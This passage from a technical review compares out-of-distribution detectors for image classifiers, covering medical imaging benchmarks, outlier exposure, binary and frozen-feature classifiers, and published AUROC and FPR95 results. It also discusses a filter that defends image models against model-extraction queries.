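- **Surgery:** A network identifies the instrument in a frame from a gallbladder operation. Near-OOD frames show different instruments or other operations, and far-OOD frames show bowel polyps or eye surgery.
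- **Brain scans:** A network separates healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease on one type of MRI scan. Near-OOD scans show strokes or tumours, or come from a CT scanner. Far-OOD scans show the heart or the abdomen.

Each task also has covariate-shifted data, such as surgical smoke or a different MRI scanner. The 24 detectors are all post-hoc. Gutbrod and colleagues ranked them by near-OOD performance because they considered those failures the most dangerous to patients. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC in percent for the top five and three familiar scores that use logits:

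| Detector | Cells | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 |
| Residual | 65.78 | 76.99 | 96.70 | 79.82 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 |
| ODIN | 61.37 | 41.78 | 59.53 | 54.23 |
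| Softmax baseline | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |
| Energy score | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 |

Residual measures how far an input's features deviate in directions where ID features hardly vary. ViM combines this measure with the energy score. No detector except the best one scored much above 65% on the cell images.

The version of Lee and colleagues' detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers performed best. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading, because it seems to respond mainly to changes in equipment and image style. It separated one set of near-OOD cells from the ID data almost perfectly, but the species, scanner and laboratory all differed. It did much worse on another set from the same scanner and institution as the ID data, where only the type of cancer differed. It was also the only one of the 24 detectors to use early layers, which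 encode edges and colours.

That pattern may also explain part of the 2020 result. The withheld lung diseases, which every method failed to detect, came from the same collection as the ID images, while several of the easier outliers came from elsewhere. A detector can score well on near-OOD data without recognizing new diseases if the images of each new disease come from a new scanner.

The winner had another advantage that is relevant to the feature classifier. Though supposedly post-hoc, it weights the layers with a logistic regression fitted to ID images and validation outliers, and those outliers came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test outliers. The other methods could use the validation outliers only to choose a few settings. The benchmark doesn't show how much of the winner's lead came from the outliers and how much from the additional layers.

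OpenMIBOOD included no feature classifier. It neither confirms nor refutes the claim that a logistic regression on learned features is the best default.

Gutbrod and colleagues did criticise the 2020 benchmark on other grounds. They considered its post-hoc methods too basic and its photographs of everyday objects of limited relevance to medicine. They also objected that most of its evaluations used a single OOD dataset or left out near-OOD data. The point about photographs weakens the recommendation most, because easy outliers raise a detector's average without making it safer. But hospitals do sometimes receive files unrelated to the task. Adding stronger normal-only detectors to the benchmark also would not by itself show that they beat the feature classifier.

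### Why confidence fails on medical images

OpenMIBOOD supports Cao and colleagues' view that the data and tasks changed the ranking. ODIN ranked fifteenth of 24 detectors. Across the benchmark, detectors that use features did better than those that use probabilities or logits, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet. On near-OOD data, the feature-based detectors had their largest lead on the brain scans, the only task with two classes. Their average AUROC there was 92.08%, compared with 52.13% for detectors that use probabilities or logits.

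Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the features of medical images form tighter groups because the images vary less than everyday photographs and usually fall into fewer classes. Pixel brightness had an average standard deviation of about 0.15 in the cell and surgery images and 0.226 in ImageNet. They offer this explanation as a starting point for further research.

The surgery network was more confident when it predicted "grasper" for unfamiliar instruments than for familiar ones. The average probability of those predictions was 79.07% in ID frames and 94.04% in frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data. The network apparently labeled any instrument "grasper" if it didn't clearly belong to another class. Methods based on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 33.71% on the pig-surgery frames, so they usually ranked outliers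 as more normal than ID images.

A classifier trained on outliers can avoid this error because it does not assume that confidence is higher on ID data. With a few images of robotic instruments in its training set, it would learn that confidence is higher on the outliers. A normal-only detector is trained without outliers, so its training data cannot reveal that its score is reversed.

But no classifier can recover information that the features have lost. Even the best detectors had difficulty detecting moderate surgical smoke, because it often drifted through parts of the frame that contained no instrument. The network had learned features for recognising instruments, and these captured little of the smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues expect that the features of a network trained to recognise organs would have captured more of it.

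### Features from larger pretrained models

Foundation models, trained on large and varied datasets for many uses, offer features that don't depend on one diagnostic task. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) used features from a vision transformer trained on general images, without training it further. They tested several detectors on OpenMIBOOD's cell images, and also on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions.

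Changing the features made a larger difference than choosing among the better detectors. On near-OOD cells, nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 61.63% with Gutbrod and colleagues' network, which was trained for the medical task, and 80.10% with the general features. Residual rose from 65.78% to 82.92%. A Mahalanobis detector rose from 63.21% to 83.80%, but Di Salvo and colleagues also normalised the features for it, so the change of features may not explain the whole gain.

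The paper's own detector, MaRS, trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the features of ID images and applies the Mahalanobis formula to the reconstruction error. It averaged 86.01% across all the tests, against 85.34% for Mahalanobis distance on the features themselves, a statistically significant gain of 0.67 percentage points. The same kind of autoencoder with an ordinary squared error averaged 81.56%, so without the covariance scaling it did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance. MaRS has the practical advantage of needing no class labels.

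Skin lesions remained difficult, with the best detector reaching 59.24% and the Mahalanobis distance 57.24%, both close to chance. The detectors had to separate lesions that arise from pigment-producing cells (the outliers) from those that do not (the ID images). As with the withheld lung diseases, the outliers came from the same collection as the ID images and differed mainly in diagnosis. Di Salvo and colleagues tested no classifier trained on outliers, so their comparison does not show whether a few outlier examples would have helped.

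In *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), a more complex detector clearly outperformed the alternatives. The detector is a normalizing flow, a network that converts complicated data into a simple distribution and so can estimate how likely an input is. On MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, the flow reached an AUROC of 93.80%, compared with 88.08% for ViM, the best of ten other post-hoc methods. But the flow used features from all five stages of a ResNet-18, while ViM uses only the second-to-last layer. The flow itself may account for only part of the difference, since additional layers may also have helped the winner of OpenMIBOOD.

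On easy tasks, a detector may not need learned features. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, compares two detectors that separate retina photographs from other medical images. One measures 39 hand-designed features, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them to a set of decision trees. The other is a fine-tuned ResNet-18. Both reached an AUROC of 1.000.

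This result supports Cao and colleagues' observation that unrelated images are easy to detect, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of outlier. The 36,801 non-retina training images and the external test data both included skin-lesion photographs and endoscopy images from the same named collections. The trees' reported speed advantage depends on counting loading time. The trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the network took 183, but 173 of those 183 were for loading the model and the image. Once both models are in memory, the network's remaining steps take about 10 milliseconds and the trees' about 16.

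### A feature classifier on lung scans

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, came closer to testing the 2020 recommendation with modern features. Their diagnostic network outlines lung tumours in three-dimensional CT scans. They first trained its encoder to fill in hidden parts of 10,432 unlabelled scans, then trained the whole network to outline tumours in 317 lung cancer scans.

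Their detector, RF-Deep, takes four blocks around the tumours that the network has outlined. This works on most outliers because the network tends to confidently outline a tumour even where there is none. For each block, RF-Deep averages the activations at five stages of the encoder, which gives 1,488 features. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then classifies each block as ID or outlier, and the detector averages the results over the scan. RF-Deep is more elaborate than logistic regression, but it also trains a small classifier on fixed features using example outliers.

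The near-OOD scans show the chests of patients with blood clots in the lungs or of patients who tested negative for COVID-19. The far-OOD scans show kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Detector | Training outliers | Blood clots | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | None | 87.30 | 84.50 | 99.20 | 99.20 |
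| Highest logit | None | 88.77 | 89.31 | 95.89 | 93.53 |
| Linear classifier | Same dataset | 92.76 | 92.36 | 98.92 | 99.94 |
| Random forest | Same dataset | 95.80 | 93.30 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Random forest | The other three datasets | 91.20 | 91.00 | 99.80 | 100.00 |

The Mahalanobis detector uses the same features as the classifiers, so the comparison shows how much the example outliers help. They helped considerably on near-OOD scans, where even the linear classifier scored 5 to 8 points higher than the detector, but made almost no difference on far-OOD scans. The linear classifier's figures appear to come from training and testing on the same outlier dataset, since the random forest's figures in the same comparison do.

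When tested on a dataset missing from its training outliers, the random forest lost 2 to 5 points on the near-OOD scans and still ranked them better than the detectors without outliers. Its FPR95 worsened more, rising on the COVID-negative scans from 25.5% to 43.2%, slightly worse than the 41.59% of the highest logit, which needs no outliers. The random forest still declined much less than the binary classifier in OD-test, as one would expect if fixed features limit overfitting. However, the training set for each near-OOD test included the other chest dataset, so the random forest had already been trained on non-cancerous chest scans.

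Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also kept two datasets out of training. On chest scans from COVID-positive patients, an average of the classifiers for the four known outlier datasets reached 94.71%, while Mahalanobis distance fell to 71.15%. The COVID-negative scans in the training data came from the same imaging archive, so some of that gap could be due to the shared source. On breast cancer scans, which came from a hospital's own records, the averaged classifiers reached 97.32% and Mahalanobis distance reached 96.40%.

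Collecting enough outliers was not a large burden, because twenty ID scans and twenty outlier scans were enough for an average AUROC above 90%. Adding more examples improved it little. The detector added at most about half a second to an analysis that already took 18.4 seconds.

Two weaknesses would matter in a clinic. When the network had outlined only a very small tumour, the averaged classifiers missed 69% of the scans with blood clots, whereas a classifier trained specifically on blood clots missed 6%. The detector also raised false alarms on lung cancer scans processed in an unfamiliar way. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan held back the scans that used one group of image-reconstruction settings and trained the detector on the rest, it rejected about 43% of the held-back scans as outliers. They attribute this to other differences that accompanied those settings, but a hospital would get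 the same false alarms whatever the cause.

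## Classifiers trained against large collections of unrelated images

The outliers in the lung-scan study were other CT scans, which a hospital would have to find and collect. Downloading a million unrelated photographs is much easier. Outlier exposure adds such a collection to the training data. The network learns to recognise its own classes and to give every class the same probability when the input is one of the unrelated images. If the collection is varied enough, the network may also become uncertain about kinds of outlier that the collection doesn't contain.

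A binary classifier can learn from the same images. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) compares it with outlier exposure and several other methods, mathematically and in experiments. It finds that these methods estimate a few shared quantities, and that most perform about equally well when trained in the same way.

### What an ideal binary classifier computes

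Suppose that a share $\pi$ of all inputs are ID and the rest, $1-\pi$, are outliers. Let $p(x|i)$ and $p(x|o)$ be the probability densities of the two kinds at an input $x$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is ID is

$$p(i|x) = \frac{\pi\,p(x|i)}{\pi\,p(x|i) + (1-\pi)\,p(x|o)}$$

A binary classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss aims for exactly this number. If it outputs $q$ for the input $x$, its expected loss there is

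$$-p(i|x)\log q - \big(1 - p(i|x)\big)\log(1-q)$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $q = p(i|x)$. With unlimited data and perfect training, no detector could separate the ID inputs from the training outliers any better.

A detector can also be built from two generative models, one fitted to ID data and one to outliers, by taking the ratio of their densities, $r = p(x|i)/p(x|o)$. Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' rule by $\pi\,p(x|o)$, and writing $\lambda$ for $(1-\pi)/\pi$, gives

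$$p(i|x) = \frac{r}{r+\lambda} = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|i)+\lambda\,p(x|o)}$$

This rises whenever $r$ rises, so the ratio and the classifier rank all inputs in the same order. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order, so both detectors get the same results whatever the value of $\lambda$. (A misprint in Bitterwolf and colleagues' Lemma 2 gives the last denominator as $p(x|o)+\lambda\,p(x|o)$.)

Many generative detectors, including the PixelCNN++ model in OD-test, use only the ID density $p(x|i)$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform random noise has a density of 1 everywhere. With noise as the outliers, the formula becomes

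$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|i)+\lambda}$$

which again gives the same ranking as $p(x|i)$ alone. Flagging inputs of low density is therefore equivalent to training a classifier to tell ID images from noise. Such a classifier has no reason to learn anything about photographs of unfamiliar objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both approaches on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ and the classifier each separated the photographs from uniform noise perfectly. Across seven other kinds of outlier, PixelCNN++ had an average AUROC of 57% and the classifier 46%, both close to chance. On house numbers, PixelCNN++ scored 7% and the classifier 71%. The two can differ because their equivalence holds only for ideal detectors. Real photographs almost never appear in uniform noise, so neither training method controls how the detector scores them.

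### Adding the network's confidence in its classes

Outlier exposure uses class labels as well as outliers. To compare it with a binary classifier, let $p$ stand for $p(i|x)$, let $K$ be the number of classes, and let $m$ be the highest class probability for $x$ on the assumption that $x$ is ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived three scores from these quantities:

| Score | Formula | Methods that use it |
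|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $p$ | Binary classifier; energy fine-tuning; background class, using that class's own probability |
| $s_2$ | $p\,m$ | Background class, using the highest probability among the real classes; binary classifier multiplied by class confidence |
| $s_3$ | $p\,(m - 1/K) + 1/K$ | Outlier exposure |

A background class is an extra output for outliers. An ideal network gives it probability $1-p$ and divides the remaining $p$ among the real classes, so the most likely real class gets $pm$. A developer can read either $s_1$ or $s_2$ from the same network.

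The formula for outlier exposure follows from its training targets. The classifier is trained to predict the correct class for ID images and to give every class a probability of $1/K$ for outliers. If an input has probability $p$ of being ID, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average of the two targets, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$. Its highest class probability is $pm + (1-p)/K$, which is $s_3$.

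Energy fine-tuning retrains a network so that the energy score from Liu and colleagues is low for ID images and high for outliers. The best compromise for an uncertain input is again a weighted average, this time of a low target energy and a high one:

$$E(x) = p\,E_{\text{low}} + (1-p)\,E_{\text{high}}$$

The energy falls steadily as $p$ rises, so an ideal version of this method ranks inputs exactly as a binary classifier does.

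The three scores can disagree. With ten classes, consider an input A that is probably ID but could belong to either of two classes, and an input B that may well be an outlier but looks very much like one particular class:

| Input | $p$ | $m$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Only $s_3$ ranks B as more in-distribution than A. Subtracting $1/K$ from $m$ gives more weight to class confidence than $s_2$ does.

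This can make outlier exposure fail where a binary classifier would succeed. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a network that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by country. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side gives each country a probability of $1/K$. Then $s_3$ is also $1/K$, however high the probability $p$ that the object is a coin. A poker chip gets the same score because its $p$ is close to 0. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ separate the coin from the chip easily.

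Class confidence is more useful when the outliers in deployment differ from those used in training. In that case $p$ may be badly wrong, and $m$ provides a second signal that depends less on the choice of training outliers.

### Good averages and a failure on similar photographs

In their main experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID data and about 8.9 million photographs from OpenImages, a general collection, as training outliers. They shrank the photographs to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels. The test outliers came from seven other sources: house numbers, classrooms, celebrity faces, two kinds of noise, CIFAR-100, and the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images.

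They trained the binary classifier in two ways. The separate version is a network of its own. The shared version adds one output to the network that recognises the ten classes, and training adjusts all the weights for both tasks together. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Detector | FPR95, average | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, average | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, plain classifier | 53.0 | 60.4 | 91.9 | 89.6 |
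| Mahalanobis distance | 36.7 | 57.2 | 91.6 | 86.8 |
| Separate binary classifier | 23.5 | 83.8 | 89.0 | 58.6 |
| Shared binary classifier | 19.6 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 68.3 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.6 | 65.6 | 93.2 | 76.9 |
| Shared binary classifier × class confidence | 16.0 | 58.8 | 97.3 | 89.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 15.2 | 54.1 | 97.3 | 90.0 |

Both binary classifiers did far better on average FPR95 than the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis detector. But the shared classifier did poorly when the outliers were CIFAR-100 images. It accepted 77.5% of them, compared with 60.4% for a plain classifier that had never been trained on outliers and 95% for random guessing.

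The choice of measure also matters. The separate binary classifier cut the average FPR95 by more than half, but its average AUROC was lower than the softmax baseline's. It rejected all the classroom and noise images at the usual threshold, which lowered its average FPR95 over the seven datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it ranked outliers only slightly better than chance.

Multiplying the shared classifier's output $p$ by the class confidence $m$ removed most of the weakness. The network is often unsure which of its ten classes to assign to a CIFAR-100 image, so $m$ is low even where $p$ is wrongly high. The combination came within a point of outlier exposure on average FPR95 and matched its average AUROC to one decimal place.

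With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the shared binary classifier had an average FPR95 of 31.9%, compared with 35.0% for outlier exposure. But it accepted 95.3% of images from CIFAR-10, the most similar outliers, so it was useless for detecting them. Results were better for a network that classifies nine broad groups of animals, with the rest of ImageNet as training outliers. There, the shared classifier accepted 10.1% of flower photographs, compared with 21.1% for outlier exposure and 60.1% for the plain classifier.

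Averaged over five combinations of ID data and training outliers, the shared binary classifier had an FPR95 of 18.9%, or 18.4% with class confidence added. Outlier exposure averaged 19.5%, and the plain classifier averaged 60.8%. A binary classifier can therefore match outlier exposure when both learn from the same varied outliers and few of the test outliers closely resemble the ID data.

Cao and colleagues' feature classifier uses fixed features, whereas the shared classifier's features were learned partly from the outliers. This training also improved the network's ordinary class probabilities. Used as a softmax baseline, they had an average FPR95 of 29.3%, against 53.0% for the plain classifier. A developer who already has a trained network would have to retrain it to get this benefit. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test a classifier on frozen features.

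Binary classifiers also need fewer class labels. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images had labels, the shared classifier could still use the unlabelled images as examples of ID data, and its average FPR95 was 28.4%. Outlier exposure used only the labelled images, and its FPR95 was 86.4%.

### The choice of outliers

Changing the training outliers made much more difference than changing the method. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other sources of outliers. The table shows average FPR95 in percent. Each average leaves out the source used for training, so the test datasets vary slightly between rows. The OpenImages networks also had extra data augmentation.

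| Training outliers | Plain classifier | Shared binary classifier | With class confidence | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 64.6 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| OpenImages | 53.0 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| House numbers only | about 65 | 73.0 | 46.3 | 63.7 |

When house numbers were the only training outliers, the shared binary classifier detected every house number but accepted every image of uniform noise. Overall, it did worse than a network trained without outliers. The binary classifier in OD-test had similarly failed on a third dataset. A background class also detected all the house numbers but missed 54% of the other outliers. Later evidence also indicates that an added "unseen" class works only for outliers similar to those in its training data.

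The best source of training outliers was 80 Million Tiny Images. With it, the shared classifier accepted 24.7% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 77.5% with OpenImages. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both taken from this collection, so its images share their size, source and processing. The classifier could not use these properties to tell the training outliers from the ID data, so it had to learn more about what the images show. Few developers will have a collection that matches their ID data this closely, and the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it after other researchers found offensive images in it.

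Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that shrinking the training outliers with a different interpolation method from the ID images is enough to make a binary classifier reach perfect training accuracy but fail to detect new outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a more general form of this problem, in which detectors trained with outliers tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets.

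A comparison by Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, shows how much can depend on which dataset plays which role. Their own detector is a Dirichlet prior network, which outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of them. This helps it distinguish an image that could belong to several known classes from one that fits none. They trained it and a binary classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, first with CIFAR-100 as the outliers and then with the roles reversed. The table gives AUROC in percent on outliers from five other datasets:

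| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 is ID: binary | CIFAR-10 is ID: Dirichlet | CIFAR-100 is ID: binary | CIFAR-100 is ID: Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImagenet | 99.0 | 99.0 | 84.8 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 93.7 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 96.8 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 98.9 | 99.3 | 91.2 | 96.5 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 88.2 | 94.5 |
| Textures | 99.7 | 99.7 | 65.4 | 85.2 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as the training outliers, the binary classifier performed about as well as the more complex Dirichlet network or better. With the roles reversed, it performed worse on every test dataset. Nandy and colleagues explain that both binary classifiers learn to separate the same two datasets, with the labels swapped. If an unfamiliar texture looks more like CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10, the first classifier correctly calls it an outlier, but the second can be expected to call it ID. The Dirichlet network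 also learns the individual classes, so it can reject an image that fits none of them.

The binary classifier's largest win, on STL-10, is also less impressive than it looks. Nine of STL-10's ten classes, such as airplanes and cats, are in CIFAR-10 too, so the classifier may have rejected these images because of how they were produced rather than what they show. The Dirichlet network, however, had a small advantage throughout the comparison, because Nandy and colleagues reported its best result from several ways of scoring each input. They concluded that a binary classifier may be unsuitable in practice because nobody knows in advance what the outliers will be like.

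### Logistic regression on frozen features

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested something closer to the feature classifier, for a security purpose. In a model-extraction attack, someone sends many images to a model that a company has made available to customers, then trains a copy on the predictions it returns. They studied the Knockoff nets attack, which uses ordinary photographs from public collections, so for a model that recognises traffic signs, nearly all the attacker's queries are outliers.

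Their filter works as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-101 network already trained on ImageNet and freeze its weights.
2. Replace its last layer with a logistic regression.
3. Train the regression to separate the company's own training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs.
4. Flag any query that it classifies as an outlier.

The features can be computed once and stored, and training then takes minutes on an ordinary processor. But each query needs an extra pass through the ResNet, which is separate from the company's model.

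Atli and colleagues tested the filter on other ImageNet photographs and on 20,000 images from OpenImages, a dataset it had not been trained on. The table shows the OpenImages results. The last three columns give the share of queries that other detectors caught when they accepted the same share of in-distribution images as the filter.

| ID images | Filter: ID accepted | Filter: queries caught | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
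|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 99% | 99% | 1% | 21% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 44% | 64% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 27% | 56% | 92% |
| Birds | 93% | 93% | 47% | 50% | 14% |
| Caltech (256 kinds of object) | 59% | 61% | 83% | 83% | 6% |

On four of the five datasets, the filter caught at least 93% of the queries and matched or beat every other detector. Its results on OpenImages were the same as on new ImageNet photographs, so changing the source of the outliers did not worsen its results. Both sources are broad collections of everyday photographs, so this change is easier than the one from house numbers to noise.

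The filter was only slightly better than guessing on Caltech. Caltech is a general collection of photographs, and 42% of its category names also appear in ImageNet. Atli and colleagues removed the overlapping categories before training, but the remaining images still resembled the outliers. The softmax baseline caught more queries at the same acceptance rate, but that rate means rejecting 41% of legitimate customers' images, which would make the service unusable. At a more reasonable acceptance rate of 95%, none of the other detectors caught more than 11% of the OpenImages queries.

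They also used the bird photographs to compare frozen features with networks trained from scratch on the same outliers. A ResNet-34 trained from scratch caught 95% of the queries and accepted 82% of the birds. Logistic regression on a frozen ResNet-34 caught 93% of the queries and accepted 89% of the birds, and with the larger ResNet-101 it accepted 93% of the birds. The frozen networks had an advantage because they had already learned to recognise ImageNet's classes, and the test queries also came from ImageNet. The comparison therefore does not show whether frozen features generalise better to new kinds of outlier.

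An attacker who knows that the model identifies birds could evade the filter by sending bird photographs, which are not outliers. Atli and colleagues argue that no OOD detector could stop such an attack.

### How many outliers a classifier needs

Binary classifiers do not always need millions of training outliers. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) tested them on anomaly detection, where the normal images have no class labels and researchers had assumed such classifiers would do badly. The usual benchmark treats one class, such as airplanes, as normal and tests whether a detector flags the other classes. The training outliers were drawn at random from a large image collection, excluding the classes used as test anomalies.

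An ordinary binary classifier reached an average AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on thirty ImageNet classes. The best previous result with outliers was 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 85.7% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, 64 random images were enough for the classifier to beat the earlier method. In a follow-up, *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) compared the classifier with a stronger method trained only on normal images, which had reached 91.6%. About 256 outliers were enough for the classifier to beat that method.

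Simple baselines can look worse than they are if researchers train them badly. In 2019, Hendrycks, Mazeika, Kadavath and Song reported 56.1% for a classifier on an ImageNet test. Ruff and colleagues later obtained 97.5% on the same test with a similar classifier. They couldn't find the cause of the difference because the earlier code was not public, but they say the earlier training batches may not have contained equal numbers of normal images and outliers.

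Ruff and colleagues also tested a classifier designed to cope with unrepresentative outliers. An ordinary classifier has a flat boundary in feature space, so it can accept inputs far from any normal image. Their hypersphere classifier accepts only a ball around the origin. It gives an image with features $z$ the following probability of being normal:

$$l(z) = e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

Training pulls normal images towards the origin and pushes outliers away. Without outliers, the loss reduces to the average of $\lVert z \rVert^2$ over the normal images, so the method becomes a detector trained only on normal images.

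The two designs performed almost equally with many outliers, but Liznerski and colleagues found that the hypersphere did better with fewer than about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and fewer than about 32 on ImageNet. To see how much a single outlier could matter, they searched for the most and least helpful ones. On ten ImageNet classes, the ordinary classifier's AUROC was 75.5% with the best image for each class and 26.3% with the worst, far below chance. They used test results to guide the search, so a developer could not expect to find the best images this way.

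Ruff and colleagues suspect that a few photographs are so informative because each contains features at many scales, from fine textures to whole shapes. They tested this by blurring the 64 outliers, which removes the fine detail first. Even slight blurring sharply reduced the AUROC, and with enough blurring the hypersphere did better than the ordinary classifier. On MNIST's small greyscale digits, the hypersphere worked with very few outliers, while an ordinary classifier needed many.

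These benchmarks are fairly easy because each has one normal class and anomalies that show different objects. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all classes but one as normal, both classifiers needed more outliers.

A large pretrained network can make the outliers almost unnecessary. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, to compare each image with the name of the normal class. Without further training, this method scored 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.88% on ImageNet. Fine-tuning CLIP as a binary classifier with outliers raised these scores to 99.6% and 99.90%. The gain was larger on photographs of textures, where the score rose from 90.2% to 94.6%.

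### Work since 2025

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* provides a recent comparison outside the usual datasets. Its ID data are photographs of apple leaves, healthy or with one of four diseases. The training outliers are 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set chosen because its images fool ImageNet classifiers. The test outliers come from three other datasets, with flowers as the near-OOD case. AUROC is in percent:

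| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Added outlier class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The added class easily outperformed outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning. At the usual threshold, it accepted 0.1% of the flowers, compared with 21.2% for energy fine-tuning and 84.7% for outlier exposure. It also classified the leaves slightly more accurately than either. The study names energy fine-tuning as the best method and leaves the added class out of the ranking because it had labelled outliers. But the other two methods used the same 1,600 outliers, also labelled as such, and none of the three trained on the test datasets, so the added class should be ranked with them.

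In theory, an added outlier class and energy fine-tuning lead to the same ranking, so the gap must come from training or from the limited data. The network with the added class started again from ImageNet weights, whereas the other two methods adjusted a network that had already learned the leaf diseases. The added-class network also used a separate yes-or-no output for each class, which raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4% even without outliers. Apple leaves are also a narrow subject, so almost any other photograph is easy to reject. The result shows that a simple method can do very well on a specialised task, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar leaf diseases, which the study did not test.

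*AOE* (2026) keeps the outliers but changes what the network learns from them. It argues against training the network to predict a uniform distribution for every outlier, because some outliers resemble certain ID classes more than others. Instead, it uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target. This improves detection, but by less when the outliers are very different from the ID classes, as most images in an unrelated collection are.

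In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) say that most work on outlier exposure has neglected the features in favour of the logits. They fine-tune the network and learn two sets of directions in feature space, one that captures most of the variation among ID images and one that does the same for outliers. An input's score is the difference between the errors in reconstructing it from each set. The boundary can be curved, unlike that of a logistic regression.

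### Tasks for which random photographs are no help

Training on unrelated images does little to help a detector recognise small defects, such as damage to a screw. Liznerski and colleagues tested this on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured goods in which the anomalies are defects of this kind. With random ImageNet photographs as outliers, the binary classifier reached an AUROC of 66% and the hypersphere classifier about 70%, while the best specialised method reached about 99%. Adding more random photographs made almost no difference.

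Suitable outliers can also be hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a factory that monitors its machines by sound. The factory can easily record healthy machines, but faults are rare, so it will have few recordings of them and little variety. Similarly, a translation system for a less widely spoken language may have no large and diverse collection of other text to train against. *AP-OOD* argues that a detector should therefore work without outliers and improve as more become available. The hypersphere classifier can do both, unlike a logistic regression.

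*BootOOD* (2025) points out that even a carefully chosen outlier collection may not reflect the fine distinctions between an ID class and near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble it. It adds that training the main network to handle many kinds of outlier can make it less accurate on ID data. *BootOOD* uses no real outliers and instead generates artificial ones from the features of ID images.

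## Classifiers trained on the test outliers, and what they show about the features

In the 2020 medical benchmark, every method failed on the withheld lung diseases, either because the features lacked the information needed or because the detectors did not use it. The same two explanations are possible whenever a detector misses outliers.

Researchers can check whether learned features contain the information needed to detect outliers by training a classifier on the features of some test outliers and testing it on others of the same kind. If it ranks the held-out examples well, the features contain that information. If it does poorly, a different score computed from the same features is less likely to help.

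### The Oracle and two kinds of error

Li and colleagues used this diagnosis to argue that most OOD detectors measure the wrong thing. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a softmax score measures how uncertain the network's class prediction is, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. For example, training a network to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes both from a dog. Their paper extends the group's position paper, *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

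Their Oracle is a linear classifier trained on features from one of four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The outliers were textures, nature photographs from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024). ImageNet-OOD takes its images from a larger version of ImageNet and leaves out the thousand classes the networks were trained on, so its photographs differ from the ID data mainly in what they show.

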